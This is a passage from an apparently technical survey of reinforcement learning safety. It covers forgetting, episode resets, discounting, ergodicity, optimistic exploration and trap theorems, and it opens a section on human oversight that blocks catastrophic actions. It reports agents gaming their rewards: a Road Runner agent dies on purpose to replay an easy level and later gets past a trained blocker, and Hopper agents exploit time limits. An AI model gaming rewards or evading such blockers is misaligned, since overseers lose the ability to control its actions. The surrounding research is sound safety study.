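These language-model studies all test whether new training erases something the model could already do. The disaster cycle happens within a single course of training, and its nearest parallel comes from mathematical and visual reasoning. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, note that when all of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, GRPO has no differences between them to learn from. The problem stops influencing training, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. By the same logic, once every attempt in a group avoids a disaster, a safety penalty provides no signal.

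Qin and colleagues rechecked problems that a model had previously solved on every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 checks (21%), at least one attempt now failed. Forgetting may not explain these failures, because a model with a steady 97% success rate on a problem would fail at least once in eight attempts about 22% of the time. Their controlled comparison is stronger evidence. Starting from the same model, they reviewed the same solved problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 training steps. Retention fell further behind that of immediate review as the delay grew.

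They then built regular review into training. Solved problems joined a queue, the model tried them again later, and any it got wrong went back into the queue. Reviews made up only about 2% of the training problems, but the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.3 to 64.1. In the hardest test in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a little replay also prevented most of the forgetting. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.9 points without replay, 2.3 when 1% of the data replayed the model's own earlier answers, and 0.7 with 10%. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead modifies the penalty for moving away from the original model so that the model can become more accurate without changing how it divides its probability among correct answers.

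These successes used a different method from the extra replay that failed in Adventure Seeker. Lipton and colleagues replayed old records of catastrophes, while Qin and colleagues had the current model try the old problem again, which shows whether it has forgotten and produces new data if it has. For disasters, this kind of review would have to take place in a simulator, because an agent that had forgotten the danger would cause the disaster during the check.

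## How resets and short episodes make ruin cheap

An agent that forgets nothing and estimates every value exactly can still treat ruin as a small loss. In most training, a disaster ends the episode and a reset restores the environment. The agent receives whatever penalty the designers set, loses the reward it could still have earned in that episode, and starts the next one undamaged. As with the robot trained in the simulator, its low estimate of the loss is correct for the training environment, and more data from that environment would only confirm it.

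### A gamble that pays 5% more

Suppose an agent can choose at each step between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 1.05 but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending everything. There is no penalty. Always playing safe earns T in an episode of T steps. An agent that always takes the risk is still running at step k with probability 0.999^(k−1), so its expected total is

1.05 × (1 + 0.999 + … + 0.999^(T−1)) = 1,050 × (1 − 0.999^T)

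(This assumes that the agent still collects its 1.05 on the step when disaster strikes.)

| Steps per episode | Always safe | Always risky | Chance of disaster if always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 51.2 | 5% |
| 99 | 99 | 99.02 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 99.97 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 664 | 63% |

The risky policy is better in episodes of up to 99 steps and worse in longer ones. The chance of disaster at each step is the same throughout the table, but a disaster in a longer episode destroys more future reward.

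An agent that can tell how much time is left does best by taking the safe action at first and switching to the risky one later. The risky action gains 0.05 but loses, on average, a thousandth of the remaining reward, so it is worthwhile whenever the agent expects to earn less than 50 after the current step. In a 1,000-step episode, the best plan is 951 safe steps followed by 49 risky ones. Lengthening the episode therefore delays the risky steps but doesn't eliminate them, and the chance of disaster per episode is still about 5%.

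A penalty of more than 50 would make the agent refuse the gamble even on the last step, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing more than 50 outweighs a gain of 0.05. Episode length matters here only because the designers relied on the loss of future reward, rather than a penalty, to deter the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows how to construct a reward under which the best policy never enters an unsafe state, provided the agent can detect danger a short time ahead.

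Discounting has much the same effect as a short episode. If the episode never ends by itself, the safe policy is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the risky one 1.05/(1 − 0.999γ). At γ = 0.97, the safe policy is worth 33.3 and the risky one 33.9, so the agent chooses the risky one. It chooses the safe policy at γ = 0.99, where the values are 100 and 95.5. The two policies are worth the same at a γ of about 0.98.

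Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, model discounting as a constant chance that the process stops at each step. A discount factor of 0.97 is equivalent to a 3% chance of stopping, so there is little reason to avoid a risky action that raises the chance to 3.1%.

Designers can't always solve this by raising the discount factor. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) raised it from 0.99 to 0.999 for four common algorithms controlling simulated robots, and performance usually got worse. On a humanoid robot that had to run without falling, the algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random behaviour. When the discount factor is close to 1, every value estimate includes a large constant shared by all states, and errors in estimating it can hide the small differences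 that matter for choosing actions. Subtracting the average reward from every reward reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Time limits and real endings

An episode can end by termination, when something final happens such as a crash, or by truncation, when it reaches a time limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common mistake of treating truncation as termination. A Q-learner counts the estimated value of the next state after an ordinary step but not after termination. A program that also leaves this value out at the time limit teaches the agent that everything after the limit has zero value.

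A simple example has two states. The agent can wait in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap, where the agent loses 1 on every further step and can never leave. If the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the reset removes the agent from the trap before it loses any reward. An agent learned similar behavior in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded mainly for moving forward. The agent could see how much time was left, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, gaining some distance before the episode ended and falling only afterward.

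That solution is correct if the task really ends at the limit. For tasks that continue, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the next state even when the time limit interrupts the episode. With this change, Hopper agents trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. In the 1.05 example with γ = 0.99 and a 50-step limit, an agent that treats the limit as an ending always gambles, because it never has 50 units of discounted reward left to lose. With the correction, its value estimates include rewards beyond the limit, and it does not gamble.

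The correction can only restore reward that the agent would have earned. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so a head-on collision and running out of time both earn 0. The agent should therefore overtake when it is one place from the exit with one step left.

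### When ending an episode pays

An agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so ending early raises its total whenever the remaining steps would add up to a negative reward. Designers often subtract a small amount at every step to encourage speed. Suppose they subtract 2 from every reward in the 1.05 example, so that a safe step earns −1 and a risky step earns −0.95. Over 1,000 steps, the safe policy scores −1,000 and the risky one about −601, mainly because disaster ends the episode and stops the penalties. An action that caused the disaster immediately would score even higher.

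The subtraction leaves the difference between the two actions unchanged at every step, but ruin now lets the agent avoid future negative rewards, whereas before it cut off future positive ones. Wan and colleagues note that adding a constant to all rewards changes the problem in this way only when episodes can end. Adding a constant instead of subtracting one can make an agent too timid. Some of the Hopper agents that Pardo and colleagues trained without discounting learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

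A reset can also put the agent in a state where it keeps earning reward. The disaster then reduces the agent's expected return by the penalty plus the value of carrying on, minus the value of restarting. If restarting is worth more than carrying on and the difference is larger than the penalty, the agent gains from the disaster.

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote that chases it. Saunders and colleagues describe a known exploit in which the agent deliberately gets itself killed on Level 1. If it dies at exactly the right time, it repeats part of that level and scores more than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. They call this a local optimum that would never trap a human player, since a player who kept practising Level 2 would eventually score more there. But the agent correctly estimated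 that, at its current skill, it would score more by dying. It later found a version of the exploit that got past a trained blocker.

Wan and colleagues measured a milder form of the same incentive. They trained some simulated robots to count only the reward before a fall and others to count the reward after the reset as well, with a penalty of 10 for each reset. Agents that counted later rewards usually earned more and fell more often. With SAC, the humanoid robot that counted them fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps and earned 8.0 reward per step, compared with 1.4 falls and 6.2 reward per step for the one that didn't.

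When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100, the average number of resets dropped in 15 of 20 combinations of robot and algorithm. The humanoid trained with SAC went from 215 resets to about 2 while earning almost the same reward excluding penalties, so most of the falls behind its earlier resets had gained it almost nothing. These falls were simulated and happened often enough for the agents to learn from them.

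### Many restarted lives and one long one

Training also differs from deployment in how many attempts the agent gets. A learner maximises its average over many restarted episodes, but the owner of a single robot or pension fund cares about what happens to that one. Suppose an agent starts with 100, and in each round a fair coin flip either adds 50% to its wealth or removes 40%. On average, its wealth grows by 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are below 100.

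A life with equal numbers of heads and tails shrinks by 10% every two rounds, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds the typical life has about 0.5 left, while the average over all lives is about 13,150 because a tiny number of extremely lucky lives raise it.

A process is ergodic if the average over many runs at one moment equals the average over time within one long run. The coin flip is not ergodic. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) let an agent choose what fraction of its wealth to stake in each round. They trained it with PPO for 100,000 episodes, then ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, and the median final wealth was 0.00025.

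They then trained an agent on the change in the logarithm of its wealth. If it stakes a fraction F, a head and a tail together multiply its wealth by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

which is largest at F = 0.25. At that stake a typical life grows by about 0.6% per round. The agent trained on logarithms ended with a median of 5,645. The ordinary agent had not failed at its own task, though. Over a million runs its average was about 48,000, while the other agent averaged 15,883 over 100 runs.

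*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a delivery robot with two routes. The direct route earns 90 points but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while the safe route earns 80. The direct route averages about 89 points on a single trip. But a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and its expected lifetime total is about 8,900 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

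The tutorial treats both examples as failures of ergodicity, but they need different fixes. A learner that counted enough future trips would choose the safe route while still maximising expected reward, just as longer episodes changed the best choice in the 1.05 example. A longer horizon does not fix the coin flip, because staking everything gives the highest expected wealth after any number of rounds. Maximising average reward per step over an unlimited time does not help either, since that objective still averages over the agent's possible lives. The designers have to change what the agent maximises, and using a logarithm amounts to making it averse to risk.

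Researchers have tried other ways of doing this when they don't know the right transformation in advance. *Beyond expected value* (2025) mixes the usual objective with a growth rate estimated along a single run. Another method described in the tutorial makes the agent face the same gamble repeatedly within an episode, carrying its wealth forward each time. As the episodes get longer, the extremely lucky runs become too rare to appear in training, so the agent learns from typical runs and becomes prudent. The same effect makes other agents careless when the rare events missing from training are disasters.

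So far researchers have tested these methods only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. The methods also protect only against the agent's own losses. If a robot injures a pedestrian and drives on, the injury doesn't reduce the robot's long-run growth unless the designers count it as a loss.

### Keeping a way back

Removing resets would make an agent lose more from ruin, but it would also make learning harder. Wan and colleagues trained four algorithms on five simulated robots without any resets, and on three of the robots none of the algorithms reliably learned the task. Occasional random resets usually helped by rescuing agents from unproductive situations and keeping them near states they had practised in. These robots could in principle recover from any position, so permanent traps did not cause the difficulty.

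Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a rule for exploring environments that contain traps. The agent may follow a policy only if it could get home with at least a chosen probability δ after its operators recall it at a random moment. A single return plan must meet this threshold across all the environments the agent considers possible. If the way back is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is final, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting home, even though a way back always exists.

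Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to compute but sometimes rules out safe actions. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Martian terrain. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214 for information gained. The rover scored 7,680 with δ at 98% and 35,975 with δ at 70%. Some caution therefore helped it learn, but the stricter setting reduced the gain. Few owners would accept the 30% risk of losing a rover that the 70% setting allows.

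*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies a related rule, under which the agent visits only states it is confident are safe and from which it can return. Both rules require a fairly good model of the environment, or at least a safe place to start.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) use one policy to attempt the task and a second that learns by trial and error, earning reward for returning the environment to its starting state. Before the first policy takes an action, the program checks the second policy's estimate of that action's value. If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this estimate is roughly the probability of getting back. When the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the second policy takes over. A person resets the environment only if the second policy repeatedly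 fails.

In one grid, the agent could earn the same reward at either of two goals, one of which it could never leave. The equal rewards didn't train the task policy to favor the goal the agent could leave, but the return policy steered the agent there. On a puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward.

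Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. And an agent can do harm and still be able to return to where it started, as when a car hits a pedestrian and then drives home.

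Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested learned resets in environments where mistakes became gradually harder to recover from. In one, an agent had to pass a zone whose inward pull was stronger than its motors. When the zone was at its largest, nearly every run of Leave No Trace and a similar method ended in permanent capture. No runs ended that way when the zone was the same size but the pull was weaker. Agents with outside resets kept learning and were not captured, but this doesn't show that they had learned to avoid traps. In a test with a walking robot, for example, the reset came before the robot's joints could fail.

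Shaik and Venkataraman also built a shield that predicts whether the agent can still get back and overrides actions that would make getting back unlikely. It cut captures from 63% of runs to none with a small zone, from 85% to 21% with a medium one, and only from 89% to 88% with a larger one. A shield with perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable prevented every capture, so the learned shield failed with the larger zone because it hadn't learned to identify those states well enough. But even perfect knowledge didn't help when a robot arm had to stop a cube sliding towards the edge of a table. At a demanding setting, the arm lost the cube in 95% of runs with or without a shield, because it couldn't reach around in front of the cube.

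## Why optimistic exploration draws agents to untested dangers

A learner has to explore to find better actions, and the rule it uses to choose untested ones also determines which dangers it meets. Many efficient rules rely on optimism under uncertainty, which means treating untested actions as if they were as good as the evidence allows. This draws the agent to whatever it knows least about, which can include the situations where disasters happen if disasters have been rare in training.

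### An average plus a bonus

The simplest version of the problem is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. A learner's regret is how much less it earns, on average, than if it always played the best machine. If the learner plays at random a fixed fraction of the time, its regret grows in proportion to the number of plays, because it never stops playing bad machines. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the best possible regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

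Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that a very simple optimistic rule, UCB1, achieves logarithmic regret. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.) As Cesa-Bianchi sets out in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, the learner plays every machine once and from then on picks the machine with the highest score:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

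Here t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that machine. After 1,000 total plays, a machine with 10 plays has a bonus of 1.18 and a machine with 900 has a bonus of 0.12. With rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that a machine's true average lies above its score is at most 1/t⁴. The logarithm makes a machine's bonus grow slowly while it goes unplayed, so the learner never abandons a machine for good, which counteracts the hot stove effect.

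Optimism is efficient because the learner either gets the high reward it hoped for or finds out that it was wrong. Suppose it picks a machine whose true average is Δ below the best one's. Barring unusual luck, that machine's score is at most its true average plus two bonuses, while the best machine's score is at least its true average. Two bonuses must therefore add up to at least Δ, which is possible only while n is below 8 ln t/Δ². In one of the test problems that Auer and colleagues used, two machines paid out 90% and 60% of the time. Over 100,000 plays, a learner that picks at random a tenth of the time plays the worse machine about 5,000 times. UCB1 plays it at most about 1,030 times on average. (Random exploration that becomes rarer at the right rate usually did better still, but only when the researchers tuned it to the problem.)

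The rule works badly when losses are rare and enormous. To allow for a possible loss of 50,000, the delivery robot has to multiply its bonuses by about 50,000. After a million trips, the bonus for a route it has taken half the time is still about 370, so the fast route's true disadvantage of 4 barely affects the choice. The robot splits the million trips almost evenly and has about 50 collisions. After a billion trips, it still takes the fast route more than a third of the time. UCB1's guarantee still holds, but it permits all these collisions as part of learning.

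### Presuming the best of a whole environment

In most reinforcement learning problems, an action also determines which state the agent reaches next, so an optimistic agent has to be optimistic about those states too. In the R-MAX algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent keeps a complete model of its environment and follows the best policy for that model. At the start, the model assigns the highest possible reward to every action in every state, and every action leads to an imaginary state where the agent earns that reward forever.

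The agent gradually replaces these assumptions with data. It records an action's real reward after the first try, but it doesn't update where the action leads until it has tried it a set number of times. After one terrible result, in the model the action still leads to the imaginary state, and a plan that looks far enough ahead may include it again. For the guarantee to hold, the set number must be at least (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon, R the highest reward and ε the tolerated error. With two states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, this worst-case figure is 512 million tries.

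*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents a more efficient algorithm, UCRL2. The agent keeps a plausible range for each reward and transition probability, and the ranges narrow as it gathers data. Among the environments that fit these ranges, it picks the one where it could get the most reward and follows the best policy for that environment. It recalculates whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles.

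With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions in each. D is the diameter, which is the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for the journey. Because T is under a square root, the regret per step shrinks towards zero. But the bound is proportional to D, and if the environment contains a trap, some journeys are impossible, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

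A better proof couldn't entirely remove this reliance on D, because Jaksch and colleagues showed that any algorithm has a regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some environment. They explain that exploring may take a learner into a bad part of the environment, from which it can need D steps to return, so a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound. Brafman and Tennenholtz similarly write that if a wrong first move leads to a state of very low value, nobody can expect a learner without prior knowledge to guess the right move. They consider their results mainly interesting for environments where every state can be reached from every other. More recent theory often keeps this assumption, as in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), where "communicating" means that the diameter is finite.

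Optimism can go wrong even when the unknown states are harmless. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) points out that designers often list states the agent can't reach, such as combinations of speed and position that are physically impossible for a car. UCRL treats these unseen states as excellent and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows in proportion to time. The paper's algorithm, TUCRL, stops trying to reach an unseen state through an action once it has tried that action often enough. The number of tries required rises with time and, with 10 states and two actions, is about 220 after a million steps.

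TUCRL can handle states the agent can't enter, but its guarantee requires that the agent can get back to where it started from any state it can reach. This rules out states the agent can enter but never leave. Fruit and colleagues note that the condition often holds in practice because episodic problems have resets. The theory of efficient exploration therefore depends on the same resets that keep catastrophes from having lasting consequences for the agent.

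### An untested road that might be a trap

Suppose the robot earns 0.9 per step on its usual road, and a second road, which it has never tried, leaves from the same gate. The second road may lead to a district where the robot earns 1 per step, or it may drop into a canal where the robot earns 0 forever. The robot has no data favouring either possibility.

An optimistic robot takes the second road immediately, because its data don't rule out a reward of 1 per step. If it ends up in the canal, it loses 0.9 on every later step compared with the usual road, or 900 after 1,000 steps and 900,000 after a million. The robot now has a correct value estimate for the second road but can never use it. If someone pulled the robot out after ten steps, it would lose about 9 and make the mistake only once.

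A robot that refuses to explore can also build up regret without limit, because it loses 0.1 per step forever if the second road leads to the better district. The robot can't tell whether the road leads there or to the canal until it takes it, so no rule can keep regret low in both cases. Researchers who want to guarantee low regret have to assume that there is no canal.

A robot that knew the probability q of the canal could calculate that the second road is worth 1 − q per step on average, and so is worth trying only if q is below 10%. The optimistic robot doesn't make this calculation. It would take the road even if its designers thought a canal was 99% likely, as long as its own data left the better outcome possible.

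A trap isn't much safer if it only sometimes catches the agent. If the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of falling into the canal on each trip and needs 500 trips to be confident about the road, it has a 0.7% chance of surviving them all.

### Bonuses for rare states

In video games and robotics, designers often encourage exploration by adding a novelty bonus to the reward. A simple bonus for entering a state is 1/√n, where n is the agent's number of visits to that state, including the current one. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the 100th and 0.01 on the 10,000th.

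Such a bonus depends on how rare a state is, whatever the reason. If the delivery robot has crossed a junction 10,000 times, crossing it again adds almost no bonus, even if the robot has never had a collision there. But the state just after a collision is new, so the first collision brings the full bonus. The better the designers prevent accidents, the longer the bonus for them stays high. A penalty of 50,000 would far outweigh the bonus, but a penalty clipped to 1 would only cancel it out. A robot that has never had a collision has no penalty in its estimates to offset the bonus for the unfamiliar places where collisions happen.

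Counting visits doesn't work when the state is an image, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the images the agent sees. The prediction error is small for familiar kinds of image and large for unfamiliar ones, and the agent receives this error as its bonus. An agent rewarded for surprise may become fixated on anything unpredictable, such as static on a television. This bonus avoids that problem because the first network always gives the same output for the same image.

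The main test of the exploration bonus was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get past a series of deadly obstacles to score, with long gaps between rewards. The agent with the bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same kind of agent without it and 4,753 for an average human. An agent trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half the rooms on the first level.

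When Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode, many of its spikes came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. After the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game. They suggest that dangerous states may be hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep their bonus high.

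That explanation is plausible but untested. Burda and colleagues noticed the behaviour by watching the agent, and they report no measurement of how often it happened or what caused it. The agent took risks that earned it no points in the game, but it was also good at jumping over the skull, so its behaviour doesn't show that it was indifferent to dying. By the measure of harm weight used here, the bonus lowers the agent's harm weight even if the agent estimates the lost points accurately, because the bonus rewards it for accepting the danger. Switching off the bonus after training wouldn't automatically undo the habits the policy had learned.

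Burda and colleagues probably made the agent bolder by letting the novelty bonus carry on across a game over, so that the agent still counted what it could discover in the next game. They argued that treating death as the end of all discovery could make a curious player "overly risk averse", when dying only means replaying the beginning. Agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms this way. For ordinary points, they kept the usual rule that a game over ends the rewards. Otherwise, an agent could die on purpose to replay an easy reward, as the Road Runner agent did.

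Later work has tried to make novelty bonuses last longer. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) trains the first network too, so that it separates similar images more clearly and the second network takes longer to match its outputs. Agents using this method completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which Burda and colleagues' agents had done only occasionally.

### Optimal from wherever the agent ends up

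A guarantee weaker than low regret can hold even in environments with traps. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, give an agent a finite list of possible environments, one of which is the real one, and do not assume that the agent can recover from mistakes. In the simplest case, where nothing in the environments is random, the agent picks the environment on the list in which it could earn the most reward, follows the best policy for it, and crosses it off as soon as something happens that contradicts it.

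After some finite time, the agent provably acts optimally at every step. Its list of possible environments is finite, so it can cross off only finitely many, and eventually observations never again contradict the one it has chosen. From then on, it receives the reward that environment predicts. No policy could get more reward, because the real environment is still on the list and the agent chose the one with the highest achievable reward.

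They also prove that the agent falls short by more than ε on at most N ln(ε(1 − γ))/(γ − 1) steps, where N is the number of environments. With γ = 0.99, total discounted reward can reach 100, and with ten environments the agent falls short by more than 1 on at most about 4,600 steps. They prove a similar result for environments with randomness, which holds with high probability.

The robot in the canal meets this standard. Its list has two environments, and it rules out the better one as soon as it hits the water. Every policy earns 0 from there, so whatever the robot does is optimal. Sunehag and Hutter compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, whereas regret is measured against the best policy from the start. An agent ruined on its second step can therefore still be optimal in the limit by their standard.

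There is still an argument for this kind of optimism. An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs may never test a possibility that would have turned out better, and Sunehag and Hutter note that it can fail to become optimal even when it considers only a few hypotheses and one of them is true. Bowling and colleagues cite a later paper by Sunehag and Hutter as finding that maximising expected utility can be strictly worse than optimism. That is a good reason to prefer optimism where mistakes can be repaired.

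### Destroyed or incapacitated

An agent that considers only a few environments possible may stop exploring before it does anything fatal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that can't rule out any environment a computer could simulate. Their theorem covers agents that meet either of two standards Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position, in every computable environment. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to meet this standard only on average over time, so it may keep exploring forever as long as it does so less and less often.

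The theorem also requires the No Heaven Assumption, under which the agent in the real environment can never approach a future where its reward stays near the maximum forever. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues count an event as accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses every real opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself.

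The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must follow every plan infinitely often. Suppose the agent has followed some plan 20 times and never does so again, although the right situation keeps recurring. Now imagine an environment identical to the real one except that following the plan a 21st time brings maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent has to become optimal there too. But the two environments look the same until the 21st try, so the agent behaves the same way in both and never makes that try. In the imagined environment, it keeps passing up maximal reward for clearly less, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same argument works for any number of tries.

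Some untested plans are fatal. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. The result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is similar but requires the dangerous situation to come up in a positive fraction of all steps.

Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. The child thought it unlikely and never tried, but was bothered that they might be missing out forever. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test even an unlikely possibility like this one.

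A small test used a 10-by-10 grid with hidden rewards and with traps that imposed a penalty of 30 per step forever. Three existing asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better than all three.

Because the theorem covers any event, it also applies to harm to other people. If the event is "the robot hits a pedestrian", either the collision happens or something removes every opportunity for it. The robot's operators could remove those opportunities without crippling it, for example by fencing off the road. Cohen and colleagues similarly say a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

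The theorem gives no timescale, so the disaster could come later than any real machine would last. It also describes an ideal that no real program meets, since *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. And it doesn't directly cover UCB1, UCRL2 or the agents of Sunehag and Hutter, which have guarantees only for narrower classes of environment. Those agents are still at risk, though. Cohen and colleagues point out that agents designed for low regret in recoverable environments were already well known to fall into traps when there are any. Their result shows that relaxing the standard from low regret to eventual optimality doesn't remove the danger.

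### The Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up on eventual optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, assigns every computable environment a prior probability, with higher probabilities for simpler environments. It updates these probabilities on new evidence and chooses the actions that maximise its expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful and naturally stops once it is certain enough, unlike an agent that gets a bonus for novelty itself. Orseau had already proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring and so isn't asymptotically optimal.

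In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 before some unknown time i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% chance to action 1 never giving a reward of 1, a 25% chance to it doing so from the beginning, and the remaining 25% to later starting times. The agent's discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

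At the start, one try of action 1 is worthwhile. With probability 0.25 it reveals a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise the agent loses one step and goes back to action 0, so the total is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from never trying. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Even if every other possibility were worth the maximum of 1, another try would be worth at most

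(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never tries action 1 again. If action 1 really starts paying at step 200, the agent misses half its possible reward forever, and an asymptotically optimal agent would not. But if action 1 carried a small chance of destruction on each try, stopping would be what kept the agent alive.

Whether a Bayesian agent avoids an untested danger depends on its prior beliefs. A robot that avoids an untested road only when it puts the chance of a canal above 10% will take the road if it puts the chance at 5%. If there is a canal, it will get just as stuck as an optimistic robot. It has no special aversion to traps, so maximising expected reward protects it only if it already considers the danger likely enough.

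Beliefs can also make an agent far too timid. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that Bayesian agents in environments with unrecoverable mistakes are vulnerable to dogmatic priors. For example, an agent might start out convinced that any departure from its current routine leads to disaster. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI with such a prior will follow a given policy forever, even a suboptimal one, as long as it earns reasonable reward. The agent never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

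According to the same work, extra exploration can reduce the agent's timidity. One option is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random based on its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. However, this brings back the danger. The Thompson sampling agent is one of the three that fell into the traps on the grid, and the theorem applies to it because it is weakly asymptotically optimal.

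### Exploration in large-scale training

Standard reinforcement learning methods for language models contain little optimism of this kind. The basic GRPO formula does not reward an attempt for being unfamiliar, and the optional penalty for moving away from the original model discourages unfamiliar attempts. Some programs add a bonus for keeping choices varied, as the Pong agent's did, but that bonus rewards randomness in general, regardless of how often the agent has tried a particular action.

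A model trained this way is less likely than an optimistic agent to seek out an untested danger or learn about it. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest systems, because frontier developers don't publish their full training methods and could be adding novelty bonuses.

Designers can also introduce optimism unintentionally. Brafman and Tennenholtz list optimistic initial values among the older forms of optimistic exploration. If an agent's estimates all start at 0 and every step gives a reward of -1 to encourage speed, each action it tries soon has a negative estimate, while the untried ones stay at 0 and look best. If the estimates are stored in a table, the agent will try every action in every state it keeps returning to. With a neural network, updating the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for others, so the effect is weaker and harder to predict.

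## Human intervention to block catastrophic actions

A learner with no prior knowledge has to cause a catastrophe to learn about it, unless someone who knows the danger watches and steps in. Driving instructors do this for human learners, and safety drivers do it for self-driving cars. But a reinforcement learner may need millions of steps of practice, far more than anyone can watch, so researchers have tried to replace the person with a program that imitates them.

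### Standing between the agent and the environment

Abel and colleagues describe such oversight as a program that sits between the agent and its environment. A person can use the program to change the actions that reach the environment, the states the agent observes or the rewards it receives. The person doesn't need to know how the agent works inside, so the same program works with any learning algorithm.

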